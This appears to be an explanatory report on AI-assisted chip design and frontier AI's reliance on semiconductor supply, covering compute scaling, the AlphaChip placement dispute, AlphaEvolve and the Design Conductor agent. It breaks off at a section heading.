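# AI-assisted chip design and the dependence of frontier AI on semiconductor supply

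## How AI chips are designed and made, and why AI depends on them

AI-assisted chip design uses artificial intelligence to do part of the work of designing computer chips. Engineers drew chip layouts by hand until about 1980. Algorithms then took over well-defined steps, and around 2018 machine learning began to predict and improve the results of individual steps, as Zang, Song and colleagues recount in *The Dawn of Agentic EDA* (2025). The newest systems are agents, which are AI models that work through a long task by themselves, using software tools and checking the results.

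AI also depends on chips to an unusual degree. Companies train and run the leading models on accelerators, chips built for the arithmetic of AI models, such as Nvidia's GPUs or Google's TPUs. One company, TSMC, manufactures nearly all of the leading accelerators, as the research group Epoch AI explains in *What you need to know about AI chips*. So AI now helps design the hardware it runs on. The parts of chipmaking that are slow, costly or scarce determine how far AI's help with design can ease this dependence.

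### From architecture to tape-out

Advanced chips all go through much the same steps in the same order, so Rubin, the accelerator Nvidia brought to market in 2026, can serve as an example. Work starts with the architecture, when architects at Nvidia, the design company, decide how many arithmetic units the chip will have, how it will reach its memory and which number formats its circuits will handle. These choices can bring large gains. Epoch AI's rough rule is that halving the precision of the numbers doubles the arithmetic a chip can do per second. Designers have already gone from 32 bits per number to 8 or 4, which leaves little room to go lower. TechSpot's *Next-gen Nvidia Rubin prototypes begin testing with leap to chiplet design* reports that Nvidia's architects also divided Rubin's processor into chiplets, smaller pieces of silicon that work as one.

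Logic designers at the same company then write register-transfer level (RTL) code, which describes what the chip's circuits do in each clock cycle. It looks like an ordinary program, but each line describes hardware, and all of the hardware operates at once.

Verification engineers at the design company check that the design meets its specification before it is manufactured. They write testbenches, programs that feed inputs to a simulated circuit and compare its outputs with those of a trusted reference. They also use formal methods, which prove that a property holds for every possible input. Simulation is slow, so a team may load the design onto an FPGA, a reprogrammable chip that can run the design before it is manufactured. A design that works on an FPGA has passed a serious test of its logic, but the speed and power consumption of the manufactured chip are still estimates.

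The next step, synthesis, is largely automatic. Electronic design automation (EDA) software translates the RTL into a netlist, which lists the logic gates and the connections between them. Specialist firms such as Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA supply this software.

Physical design turns that list into positions and wires on silicon. Engineers at the design company or a partner do this work. Broadcom, for example, helps Google with its TPUs. The engineers trade power, performance and area (PPA) against one another. Spreading the gates out leaves more room for wires, for example, but longer wires slow the signals and use more energy. The stages also affect each other. A change in the RTL can crowd the wires in one corner of the layout, and if a signal arrives too late for its clock cycle, the team may have to revise the RTL.

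The design phase ends with tape-out, when the company sends the finished layout to a foundry, which manufactures chips that other companies design. Until then, the chip exists only as files.

### What a design costs, and where the effort goes

*Design Conductor 2.0* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) puts the cost of taking a new chip to tape-out at more than $400 million and the time at 18 to 36 months, for teams of hundreds of people who typically start from an existing design. All three authors work for Verkor, which builds a chip-design agent, so they have some interest in a high figure. Press reports give similar figures, however. In a Reuters story carried by The Star, *Exclusive-Anthropic weighs building it own AI chips, sources say* (2026), industry sources put the cost of an advanced AI chip at roughly half a billion dollars. Reuters later reported that designing a single generation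 costs hundreds of millions and takes a year or more to produce viable hardware. None of these sources itemises the costs, so half a billion dollars is best treated as an order of magnitude.

A mask is a patterned plate from which a lithography machine projects one layer of the circuit onto the silicon, and a chip design needs a whole set. For N2, TSMC's most advanced process, Krishna and colleagues cite an estimate of more than $30 million per set, which is less than a tenth of the design budget. A software company can repair a fault with an update, but a chip company that finds one in finished silicon may have to pay for a "re-spin", which involves a corrected layout, new masks and another pass through the factory.

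Design teams spend so much of their time on verification because they fear that outcome. Siemens EDA's *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), a survey of 604 people on chip and FPGA projects, found that verification takes roughly half of project time and that most projects run late. Zang and colleagues put verification at over 60% of the design cycle. By either figure, it is the largest single target for speeding up design with AI. For example, if verification takes half of a two-year project, a tool that halved verification time would bring tape-out forward by about six months.

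Verification still misses many faults. In Siemens EDA's *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), only 5% of respondents reporting on manufactured chips said their first silicon was good enough for production, down from 14.4% in 2024. Harry Foster, Siemens's chief verification scientist, who reported the results, declines to name a single cause. Chips now combine many processors with embedded software and with safety and security requirements, and faults increasingly arise where these interact. Siemens sells verification software, and a survey of volunteers is imprecise, but a fall this large is hard to dismiss.

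AI was already common in verification when first-silicon success fell. In the same survey, 82.8% of participants reported using AI in verification beyond trials, though only 9.0% described it as broadly integrated, according to Siemens EDA's *AI in Functional Verification* (2026). Together, these findings suggest that scattered use of AI tools has not kept pace with the growing complexity of chips. AI may still have helped, since success might have fallen further without it.

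### From tape-out to a working accelerator

Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, announced in 2025 that Rubin had taped out and was "in fab", Tom's Hardware reported in *Nvidia's Rubin GPU and Vera CPU taped out*. This meant the foundry TSMC had begun making it. TSMC makes chips on wafers, which are thin discs of extremely pure silicon, typically 300 mm across, according to *How AI Chips Are Made* by the think tank IAPS. Its engineers print the circuit onto each wafer layer by layer, using extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography for the finest patterns. Only the Dutch company ASML builds EUV machines. The engineers then cut the wafer into individual pieces of silicon called dies.

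A bare processor die is of little use for AI, because it can calculate far faster than ordinary memory can supply it with data. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron therefore make high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit directly beside the processor. TSMC joins the processor and memory in one unit using CoWoS, its version of a step called advanced packaging. Both HBM and packaging have limited accelerator production in recent years. Electronics manufacturers such as Foxconn then build the finished units into servers. NVIDIA says that more than 350 factories in 30 countries help produce its Rubin generation.

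All six chips of Nvidia's new Rubin platform had come back from its manufacturing partners by January 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia CEO Says Rubin Chips Are on Track, Demand Is Strong* (2026). Epoch AI notes that Nvidia had still booked no Rubin sales by the end of July. Rubin sales were $20 billion in the next quarter, as Shilov reported in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). Roughly a year therefore passed between tape-out and revenue. Better design tools can shorten that interval only indirectly, by preventing re-spins.

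In December 2026, Nvidia was shipping more than 1,000 racks of Rubin GPUs a month, the fastest ramp in its history, according to the Korean journalist 박 (2026) in *엔비디아 베라 루빈 '폭풍 출하'…한국산 HBM4도 '불티'*. A standard rack holds 72 GPUs, each with eight stacks of HBM, so 1,000 racks a month require 72,000 GPUs and 576,000 memory stacks.

At this scale, production costs far more than design. Epoch AI estimates that four large chip designers spent a total of about $53 billion in 2025 on components for their accelerators (processor dies, packaging, HBM and smaller parts). A half-billion-dollar design is about 1% of that. Even with several designs in progress at each company, cheaper design would barely change the total costs of a firm like Nvidia. It would matter more to a newcomer, which must spend half a billion dollars on a design to enter the market. For an established firm, the value of AI in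 design lies mostly in getting a better chip or getting it sooner, because every unit produced benefits from the improvement.

### Why capability depends on compute

Demand on this scale comes from the way AI models work. A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters. Training adjusts them by running text through the model in small pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word. Compute, the amount of calculation available to train or run a model, is counted in single arithmetic operations, and a simple rule gives the amount that training needs:

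training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The factor of six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. Processing the token takes two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to change the parameter to reduce the error takes about four more. In models that use only some of their parameters for each token, only those parameters count. Larger models benefit from more text, so developers tend to increase both model size and the amount of text, and doubling both quadruples the compute. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that more compute, power and data have "consistently led to better performance".

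An illustrative example shows what the rule means in chips. A model with 1 trillion active parameters, trained on about 83 trillion tokens, needs 6 × 10^12 × 8.3 × 10^13, or about 5 × 10^26 operations. Epoch AI gives the same figure for Grok 4, the largest training run in its records. Suppose that each chip sustains 10^15 operations per second, which is about half of what Nvidia's widely used H100 can do on paper with 8-bit numbers. Then:

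- 5 × 10^26 operations ÷ 10^15 operations per second = 5 × 10^11 chip-seconds
- 100 days = 8.64 × 10^6 seconds
- 5 × 10^11 ÷ 8.64 × 10^6 ≈ 58,000 chips

If a better design let each chip do 30% more work, the same run would need 58,000 ÷ 1.3, or about 44,500 chips, which is 23% fewer. A developer who kept all 58,000 would finish in 77 days instead. Manufacturers promise larger gains between generations. NVIDIA (2026) advertised that Rubin needs a quarter as many GPUs as its predecessor, Blackwell, to train models that use only part of their network at a time. A fourfold gain would reduce the example to about 14,500 chips. However, the comparison is NVIDIA's own and covers the whole system of processors, networking and software.

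Training the final model accounts for only part of the demand for chips. Answering users takes about two operations per parameter for each token, a third of the training rate, but it continues for as long as the model is in service. The trillion-parameter model in the example would match its training compute after processing 250 trillion tokens, or 250,000 for each of a billion users. Researchers also need chips to test ideas before a large run. Epoch AI estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that OpenAI divided its compute about evenly in 2025 between serving users and research and development. In 2024, most of the research share went to experiments rather than final training runs.

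### How fast compute and the stock of chips are growing

Epoch AI publishes the most detailed public estimates of these quantities. The table gives its rates as of late 2026, except for the growth in run length, which comes from an earlier analysis.

| Quantity | Growth per year | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Compute used to train the leading language models | 5× | since 2020 |
| Total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5× | since 2024 |
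| Performance of a single chip | 1.6× | since 2015 |
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.5× | since 2023 |
| Length of the leading training runs | 1.4× | since 2020 |

To add up different chips, Epoch AI converts them into H100-equivalents, dividing each chip's peak 8-bit speed by that of an H100. By the end of 2025, designers had sold a total of about 20 million H100-equivalents, three times the total a year earlier, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The number of physical chips also happened to be about 20 million. These figures are estimates based on revenues, prices and company statements. For most of the estimates in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the upper end of the 90% confidence interval is about twice the lower end. A chip's peak speed can also differ from its speed in use.

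If the computing power sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year and the performance of each chip grows 1.6-fold, the number of chips made must also grow about 1.6-fold. About half of the growth, on a multiplicative scale, therefore comes from factories making more chips, which a design tool could not improve. This split is approximate because the periods in the table differ. Some of the per-chip gain also comes from the denser transistors that foundries provide, rather than from chip design.

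The 58,000 chips in the example are a small fraction of the world's stock of 20 million. Colossus 2 in Memphis, the largest known AI data center, has 1.5 million H100-equivalents and could do the same run in about four days at the same speed per chip. But the leading developers are still constrained by supply, because their needs grow faster than the stock. OpenAI roughly quadrupled its computing power in each of 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock tripled in 2025. OpenAI could grow faster than the stock because it and Anthropic together still used only 15–20% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. Epoch AI gives a simple example in which two companies that together hold a fifth of the total grow fourfold a year while the total grows threefold. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. After that, they can grow only as fast as chip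 production does.

Developers can do little to reduce their need for more chips by training models for longer. Epoch AI calculates that runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile, because a run started later with better chips and methods would overtake them. It estimates that developers will reach this limit around 2027 on current trends.

### Whether better algorithms reduce the need for chips

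Better software may substitute for faster chips. An algorithm that halves the operations needed for a given result gives the same speedup as a chip that runs twice as fast, and it doesn't require a new factory. In the example, such an algorithm would cut the number of chips needed from 58,000 to 29,000.

Such savings are large. In March 2026 Google announced TurboQuant, a method for compressing the temporary store of intermediate results that a language model keeps while it reads and writes. Krishna and colleagues describe a version that shrinks this store by a factor of 4.3 with no loss of quality, and they report that the announcement moved memory makers' share prices. Epoch AI estimates that the price of reaching a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the task. Better algorithms account for only part of that fall, since prices also reflect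 cheaper hardware and competition between sellers. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports a narrower measure, finding that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while the underlying computing power grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of nominal computing power could therefore do about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier, through some mix of better software and better-balanced hardware.

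The usual reply is that developers use the savings for more or larger runs and to serve more users, and the evidence from 2026 fits this well. Six weeks after the TurboQuant announcement, Krishna and colleagues still described memory as in short supply. According to Epoch AI, hourly GPU rental prices rose by about 30% in the first months of the year, whereas a surplus of chips would have lowered them. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that by June, demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple the previous year's amount. Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure rose from $433 million in all of 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

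This does not prove that efficiency caused the extra demand, because models also became more useful over the same period, above all for programming, and customers would have wanted more of them anyway. But the reply holds as long as developers find profitable uses for every chip that better algorithms free, and so far they have. A developer with good algorithms and many chips also stays ahead of one with only good algorithms, so efficiency gives no company a reason to stop buying chips.

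The objection would be stronger if spending stalled. AI companies' capital expenditure was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026. Epoch AI calculates that once the leading developers are using most of the world's compute, fourfold annual growth in compute would require this spending to more than double every year, even after allowing for better chips. That would be feasible only if AI dramatically accelerated economic growth. If budgets were fixed, progress would have to come from algorithms and the performance of each chip, and AI in chip design could contribute most to chip performance.

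## Google's use of AI in designing its TPU chips

Google has used two AI systems to design parts of its TPUs. AlphaChip does part of the physical design, arranging large blocks of circuitry on the silicon. AlphaEvolve rewrites code, including the register-transfer level (RTL) code for a circuit inside the TPU. AlphaChip's layouts are in manufactured chips that run in Google's data centers, and few AI design tools have a comparable record. But chip-design researchers have argued for years about whether it arranges blocks better than older methods do.

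### How AlphaChip places blocks

A section of a chip can contain millions of standard cells, which are single logic gates, and a few hundred macros, which are large ready-made components, mostly memory arrays. Macro placement means choosing positions for the macros on the canvas, the rectangle of silicon available to that section. The cells and wires have to fit around the macros, so a poor arrangement makes the wires longer.

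*Chip Placement with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues, 2020) treats macro placement as a sequence of moves, as in a board game. The program divides the canvas into a grid, which averaged about 30 rows and 30 columns in the experiments. It places the macros one at a time, each centred on a grid cell, starting with the largest so that big macros are placed while there is still room for them. Ariane, an open-source processor that both sides of the later dispute use as a test, has 133 macros and therefore takes 133 moves. With 900 cells to choose from at each move, there are about 10^393 possible sequences, though many of them would put macros on top of each other.

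Before each macro is placed, a neural network receives a numerical summary of the netlist, a description of the macro, general facts about the design, and a mask that rules out grid cells where the macro would not fit. It then rates how promising each remaining grid cell is. After the last macro is placed, a simpler algorithm places the standard cells. It groups them into a few thousand clusters and treats the wires as springs that pull connected clusters together, while overlapping clusters push each other apart.

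The network then receives a single reward for the game, based on the finished layout. Training makes the moves that led to high rewards more likely in future games. This is reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward rather than from correct examples. Training takes hundreds of thousands of games, and commercial design software can take hours, sometimes more than a day, to evaluate one layout properly. AlphaChip therefore learns from a "proxy cost", a rough score that a computer can calculate almost instantly.

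Engineers can also train the network on older designs before using it on a new one, a step called pre-training. Mirhoseini and colleagues reported that this made training on a new design eight times faster.

### How the reward ranks two layouts

The proxy cost is a weighted sum, and the reward is its negative, so a lower cost earns a higher reward:

proxy cost = wire length + 0.5 × density + 0.5 × congestion

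For each connection, the wire length is half the perimeter of the smallest box that contains its end points, or (max x − min x) + (max y − min y). Density measures how tightly components are packed, and congestion measures how much of the space for wires is in use where wires are most crowded. In the 2020 version, density was a fixed limit rather than part of the cost. *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2023) used the weights above on the advice of Google engineers. In Google's published code, the default density weight is 1.

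A toy example shows how much the weights matter. Suppose three blocks, A, B and C, each fill one cell of a 4 × 4 grid, with one wire joining A to B and another joining A to C. In a spread-out layout, A is in the bottom-left corner, B in the bottom-right and C in the top-left. Each wire is 3 cells long, so the total wire length is 6. In a compact layout, A stays where it is, with B directly to its right and C directly above it. Each wire is then 1 cell long, so the total is 2.

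Dividing wire length by 12, the most that two wires could need on this grid, puts it on a similar scale to the other two quantities. Density is the covered share of the fullest quarter of the canvas. Congestion is the share of wire capacity used in the busiest cell, assuming each cell has room for four wires. In both layouts the busiest cell is A's, with two wires.

| Layout | Wire length | Density | Congestion | Cost with density weight 0.5 | Cost with density weight 1 |
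|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread out | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| Compact | 0.17 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.79 | 1.17 |

The compact layout earns the higher reward when the density weight is 0.5, but the spread-out layout does when the weight is 1. The people who set the weights therefore partly decide which layouts count as good, and a high score is useful only if the layouts that earn it also produce fast, efficient chips.

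### What Google reported

The Nature paper of June 2021 claimed that in under six hours the method produced layouts "superior or comparable to those produced by humans in all key metrics". The six hours excluded 48 hours of pre-training on 20 other blocks. According to the earlier preprint, the best alternatives took experts several weeks for each of the dozens of blocks in a modern chip. The Nature paper reported results for five TPU blocks, comparing the method with human designers, an academic program called RePlAce, and simulated annealing, a search method from the 1980s.

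Google uses layouts generated by AlphaChip, its AI system for chip design, in its TPUs. *That Chip Has Sailed* (Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, 2024) lists 10 AlphaChip layouts that taped out in the TPU v5e in August 2020, 15 in the v5p in September 2021 and 25 in Trillium, the sixth generation, in October 2022. Google also adopted seven in Axion, a general-purpose data-center processor. *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* (Google DeepMind, 2024) reports that AlphaChip reduced wire length compared with the TPU team's own placements in all three generations, and that the phone-chip designer MediaTek has extended the method for its own products.

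These figures are counts of the blocks that AlphaChip laid out, and people and conventional software designed the rest of each chip. Wire length is also part of the score that AlphaChip is trained to improve. Google has not published a measured gain in speed, power or cost for any finished TPU.

### How the dispute unfolded

The first challenge came from another team at Google, which worked with outside co-authors and found that a better version of simulated annealing beat the new method. Google declined to publish their draft in February 2022, after an internal committee concluded that the experiments did not support the paper's claims.

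In February 2023, Andrew Kahng's group at the University of California, San Diego published its own replication. Kahng had written the commentary that introduced the paper in Nature, and he later retracted that commentary. Google had released code in 2022, but it supplied two important components only as compiled programs, so the group reconstructed them. In the group's tests, human designers, simulated annealing and commercial software from Cadence generally performed better than Google's method.

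Igor Markov, a chip-design researcher, drew on both studies in *The False Dawn* (2023), which argued that errors in conduct, analysis and reporting had undermined the integrity of the Nature paper. That September, Nature added a note to the article warning that its editors were investigating the performance claims. Goldie and colleagues quote an editor as concluding in April 2024 that "there is little that actually needs correcting". Nature removed the note in September 2024 and published an addendum by the authors. At the same time, Google released a pre-trained network and named the method AlphaChip. Two months later, Markov restated his critique in *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement* (2024), and *That Chip Has Sailed* replied to it.

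Markov also cited allegations of fraud that a dismissed Google researcher had made in a lawsuit. Goldie and colleagues deny misconduct and quote a Google investigator's sworn statement that the researcher said he had no evidence for his suspicion.

Few participants in the dispute are neutral. Goldie and colleagues point out that Markov held a senior job at Synopsys, which sells competing software, and that he did not disclose his part in writing the Google draft he cited. Kahng helped create RePlAce, one of the methods AlphaChip was supposed to have beaten. Google has never released the TPU blocks it used to support its main claims.

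The best evidence is therefore a test that outsiders can repeat. Kahng's group redid its study to answer the objections in *That Chip Has Sailed*, and a peer-reviewed IEEE journal accepted the new version in December 2025. The group tried three open designs in three manufacturing technologies, for nine cases in all. It finished every layout with the same commercial software, which estimated the final wire length, power and timing, but none of the layouts was made into a chip.

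The table shows one of the nine cases, BlackParrot, a four-core processor in a 12-nanometre technology. This case has the widest gap in wire length between AlphaChip and Cadence's software. Wire length and power are relative to pre-trained AlphaChip's results. The timing shortfall is the total time by which late signals miss their deadlines, measured in clock periods. Lower is better in every column.

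| Method | Wire length | Power | Timing shortfall | Proxy cost | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaChip, pre-trained by Google | 1.00 | 1.00 | 43 | 0.83 | 51 |
| AlphaChip, not pre-trained | 1.19 | 1.03 | 80 | 0.94 | 48 |
| Simulated annealing | 0.87 | 0.98 | 46 | 0.68 | 9 |
| Cadence's placement software | 0.66 | 0.95 | 139 | 0.88 | 0.3 |
| Human expert | 0.71 | 0.95 | 15 | 1.11 | under 12 |

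### Pre-training and compute

Goldie and colleagues object mainly that the 2023 replication left out pre-training. They compare this to testing AlphaGo, Google's Go-playing program, before it had seen a game. On Ariane, they say, an untrained network took 48 hours to approach what a pre-trained one produced in six. Cheng and colleagues reply that Google had not released pre-training scripts at the time. Google had also written in its instructions that training from scratch gave results as good as or better than the published ones.

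The new tests of the network that Google pre-trained on 20 TPU blocks show that pre-training can help considerably. It shortened the wires by 16% in the BlackParrot case and allowed AlphaChip to finish a design with 532 macros on which training from scratch had failed. Markov had called the effect small at best, which now looks too dismissive. However, pre-training did not bring the promised speedup on Ariane, and simulated annealing still reached a lower proxy cost in six of the nine cases. AlphaChip's three wins all came on the largest of the three designs, which is a reason not to rule it out for large blocks, although annealing won narrowly on the 532-macro design.

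Google may still get more from pre-training than outsiders can. Its engineers can pre-train a network on one TPU generation and then use it to place similar blocks in the next, whereas the public tests use a network pre-trained on TPU blocks to place unrelated processors. Outsiders can't measure the difference without the TPU designs. Markov also worries that Google's undisclosed training data might include the test designs. Such overlap would inflate AlphaChip's results, so it can't explain why AlphaChip lost most of these comparisons.

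A shortage of compute is unlikely to explain AlphaChip's results. The 2023 study ran 26 programs to generate practice games, against 512 in the Nature paper, and used 8 GPUs instead of 16. For the new version, Cheng and colleagues raised the number of programs to 256 and doubled the recommended length of training. They kept the 8 GPUs, as a follow-up paper by Google researchers had recommended. On Google's public version of Ariane, this setup reached a proxy cost of 0.761, slightly better than the 0.787 in Google's published run.

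AlphaChip used far more compute than competing methods. For the BlackParrot processor design in an older manufacturing technology, Cheng and colleagues count about 21,500 CPU-hours for pre-trained AlphaChip, treating one GPU as ten CPUs. Simulated annealing used about 900 CPU-hours, and Cadence's software used fewer than three.

### Initial placements

Markov alleged that the Nature paper had left out a step. Before running AlphaChip, Google's engineers used commercial software to give every component a provisional position, then used these positions to help group the standard cells into clusters. If the positions carried useful information, AlphaChip was benefiting from the kind of software Google claimed it outperformed. In the 2023 replication, using the positions improved important results by 7–10%.

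Goldie and colleagues reply that the network never sees the positions, which were used only to even out the sizes of the clusters. When they repeated the process on a TPU block without the positions, the wire length fell slightly, from 5,176 to 5,133. Google has since dropped the step.

The public evidence now supports Google on performance. When Kahng's group repeated its own experiment with the newer code and longer training, the final power and timing were about the same or better without the provisional positions. The complaint about disclosure is fairer, since Google documented the step only in June 2022, a year after the Nature paper appeared.

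### Simulated annealing and commercial software

Simulated annealing starts with a complete layout and makes random changes, such as swapping two macros. It keeps changes that improve the layout. Early in the run it also accepts some that make it worse, so that it does not get stuck with a mediocre layout, and it accepts fewer of these as the run goes on.

The critics argued that the Nature paper had compared AlphaChip with a weak version of simulated annealing, which lacked two useful kinds of move. Goldie and colleagues respond that Google's committee could not trust the internal draft's numbers, and that simple scripts had produced better results with AlphaChip than the draft's improved annealing had. This dispute depends on data inside Google, but Kahng's group has published its own annealing program, and other researchers have reproduced its results. It gave shorter final wires than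 pre-trained AlphaChip in seven of the nine cases, while AlphaChip had better timing in a small majority. On public designs, annealing is at least AlphaChip's equal and takes much less computing power.

A deeper problem is that proxy cost may not predict the quality of the finished layout. In the table, the human expert's layout has the worst proxy cost of the five but the best timing, and its wires are 29% shorter than AlphaChip's. Cheng and colleagues also ranked 30 AlphaChip layouts of Ariane by proxy cost and by their final results. On a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, the agreement was 0.40 for wire length, 0.32 for power and less than 0.1 for timing. Goldie and colleagues note that language models also learn from a noisy target when they train to predict the next word. This comparison helps AlphaChip only if a better proxy cost reliably leads to a better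 chip, and there is little sign of that for timing.

Cadence's software produced the shortest wires in eight of the nine cases and took minutes rather than days. Goldie and colleagues consider this comparison unfair because the product is closed, and the version in the 2023 study came out years after their method, AlphaChip, and may build on it. Cheng and colleagues therefore also tested the 2019 version, which predates the Nature paper and so could not have borrowed from it. On Ariane in a 7-nanometre academic technology, its wires were still 13% shorter than pre-trained AlphaChip's, though its timing was slightly worse.

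Google has contrary evidence from a blind comparison that its engineers ran on 20 TPU blocks in May 2020. Experts ranked the layouts without knowing which method had produced them. AlphaChip beat one leading commercial program by 13 to 4, with 3 ties, and another by 15 to 1, with 4 ties. Goldie and colleagues say that software licences prevent them from publishing such comparisons in full. The result could well be right for TPU blocks, but outsiders cannot check it. When *Communications of the ACM* asked Google for benchmarks of AlphaChip's performance, the company did not provide them.

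If the older methods are this good, it is unclear why Google kept using AlphaChip. Markov suggests that Google was "dogfooding", the common practice of using a company's own product even when it is inferior, perhaps on blocks that do not limit the chip's speed. Goldie and colleagues call this absurd for a multibillion-dollar chip program, and say that the TPU team took a long time to trust AlphaChip's layouts, even after the layouts had beaten those of human experts on the usual measures. The rise from 10 blocks to 25 suggests that engineers found AlphaChip useful, but does not show that it was the best program they could have used. Researchers are still working on the problem, as the title of *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) indicates.

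The dispute over AlphaChip matters less for chip supply than its intensity suggests. AlphaChip can save engineers weeks of work on a chip block and may make a TPU somewhat more efficient, but each TPU still needs the same foundry, memory and packaging.

### AlphaEvolve and the TPU's arithmetic

AlphaEvolve improves code by combining a language model with evolutionary search, which repeatedly varies the best solutions found so far. As Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) describe in *AlphaEvolve*, a person first supplies a working program and an automatic test that scores each new version. The system picks earlier versions from a database and puts them in a prompt, along with their scores. Google's Gemini models then propose specific edits. The system applies the edits, tests the result and stores it in the database, where later versions can build on it. Candidates face easy tests first and go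 on to more demanding ones only if they do well.

AlphaEvolve's model can make many bad suggestions without spoiling the result, because automated tests filter them out. Relying on these tests limits AlphaEvolve to problems that a computer can score. Circuit design suits it because software can check whether two circuits behave identically and estimate each one's size and power use.

In May 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) announced that AlphaEvolve had rewritten part of a highly optimised circuit that TPUs use to multiply matrices, the main operation in AI models. AlphaEvolve's version, written in the hardware language Verilog, removed some unnecessary bits. It had to pass verification to confirm that the circuit still worked correctly, and Google then included it in the design of an upcoming TPU.

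Novikov and colleagues call this small change a "functionally equivalent simplification", and the announcement gave no figure for the area or power saved. Synthesis software also removes redundant logic, so the saving in the finished chip may have been smaller than the change to the code suggests. The same announcement reported a much larger gain from software, a scheduling method that AlphaEvolve found for Google's data centers. It recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources and works on chips Google already owns.

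A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) described the system as a regular tool for optimising the next generation of TPUs. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, said one of AlphaEvolve's circuits was "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that Google built it into the silicon. The update is good evidence that Google's engineers now use AlphaEvolve routinely, but it again gave no measurements, so it doesn't show how much better the chips are. OpenAI has also used AI to optimise arithmetic circuits for its Jalapeño chip. Newer agents such as Design Conductor attempt the whole design flow.

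### Ricursive Intelligence

AlphaChip's two lead inventors, Anna Goldie and Azalia Mirhoseini, have since founded Ricursive Intelligence, which aims to automate much more of chip design than macro placement. It does not appear to have released a chip or published a benchmark result that outsiders could check. A test on open designs against current commercial software would be especially informative, because it would avoid the secrecy around TPU blocks that has prolonged the AlphaChip dispute.

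## Design Conductor and Redwood, agents that design a whole chip

AlphaChip and AlphaEvolve each handle one step of chip design, and people and conventional software do the rest. Two startups, Verkor and Architect Labs, have built agents that handle nearly all the steps. In an earlier project, Chip Chat, researchers at New York University designed a small processor in 2023 by conversing with OpenAI's language model GPT-4. They then had the chip manufactured, as NYU Tandon's *From "Chip Chat" to "Chip In Hand"* describes. Verkor's agent, Design Conductor, can work for hours without further instructions, but no factory has yet made the processor it designed.

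### From 219 words to a layout

As Krishna, Krishna and Chin (2026) explain in *Design Conductor*, the agent received a 219-word document and produced layouts for several versions of a processor, VerCore, within 12 hours. VerCore runs programs written for RISC-V, an open instruction set (the list of basic commands a processor can carry out). It handles only whole numbers, which it can multiply but not divide.

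The document specified a five-stage pipeline. The stages fetch an instruction, decode it, execute it, access memory, and write the result to a register, a small storage location inside the processor. Each stage can work on a different instruction, so up to five are in progress at once. The document also set three goals: a clock rate of 1.6 GHz, an average of at most 1.5 clock cycles per instruction, and the highest possible score on CoreMark, a standard test for small processors.

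Verkor gave the agent manuals, a compiler and Spike, a program that simulates a correct RISC-V processor. The agent consists of many sessions of general-purpose language models, which share files and a long-term memory. The sessions can run commands, edit code and start further sessions for subtasks. Verkor keeps the rest of the agent's construction secret.

The agent first wrote a proposal describing each stage and how the stages would interact. It then reviewed its plans by tracing instructions through them cycle by cycle. For the multiplier, it worked through seven situations, such as two multiplications in a row, and found two major concerns and three minor ones, but no critical faults.

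Next it wrote the RTL and a testbench for each module, and did not move on until every module passed. It then ran whole programs on the simulated processor and compared each register write and memory access with Spike's. Once these matched, it began physical design using the free software OpenROAD.

The slowest signal limits the chip's clock speed. At 1.6 GHz, each signal has 625 picoseconds (trillionths of a second) to arrive. The agent read OpenROAD's timing reports, found the signals that arrived late and rewrote the RTL to shorten their paths. For example, it split the multiplier into four balanced stages, after which the multiplier alone could run at 2.57 GHz.

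The agent also compared two ways of handling branches, the instructions that can send a program to a different place. In one version a taken branch wasted one clock cycle, and in the other it wasted two but left more time for each signal. If one instruction in six is a taken branch and nothing else causes delays, the average instruction needs 1.17 cycles in the one-cycle version and 1.33 in the two-cycle version, so the two-cycle version must run its clock 14% faster to keep up. The agent took both versions to a layout and concluded that the one-cycle version was fast enough.

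### Tracing a failed jump

One comparison with Spike exposed a fault in how VerCore handled jumps. The third register write in a test program should have put the base-16 value 0x3224 in register x2, but VerCore put 0x300c in register x5.

The agent converted the simulator's recording of 403 signals into a table and searched it with a Python script. It then decoded the test program and found that the instruction at address 0x2008 was a jump to 0x2020, so the processor should have skipped everything in between. But a pipelined processor fetches the next instruction before it has finished the current one, so VerCore had already fetched the instruction at 0x200c. A correct processor "flushes" such an instruction, marking it invalid so that it has no effect. VerCore had detected the jump but had not flushed the pipeline.

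The recording showed the unwanted instruction entering the execute stage one cycle after the jump and writing to x5 two cycles later. This instruction adds 0x1000 to its own address, 0x200c, which gives 0x300c, the wrong value the test had caught. The agent usually then repairs the logic and reruns the test.

The published proposal specifies a flush after each jump, so the mistake was probably in the code, where a more careful review of the plan would not have found it. The agent found the mistake because it had correct results from Spike, which people had written separately.

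### What VerCore amounts to

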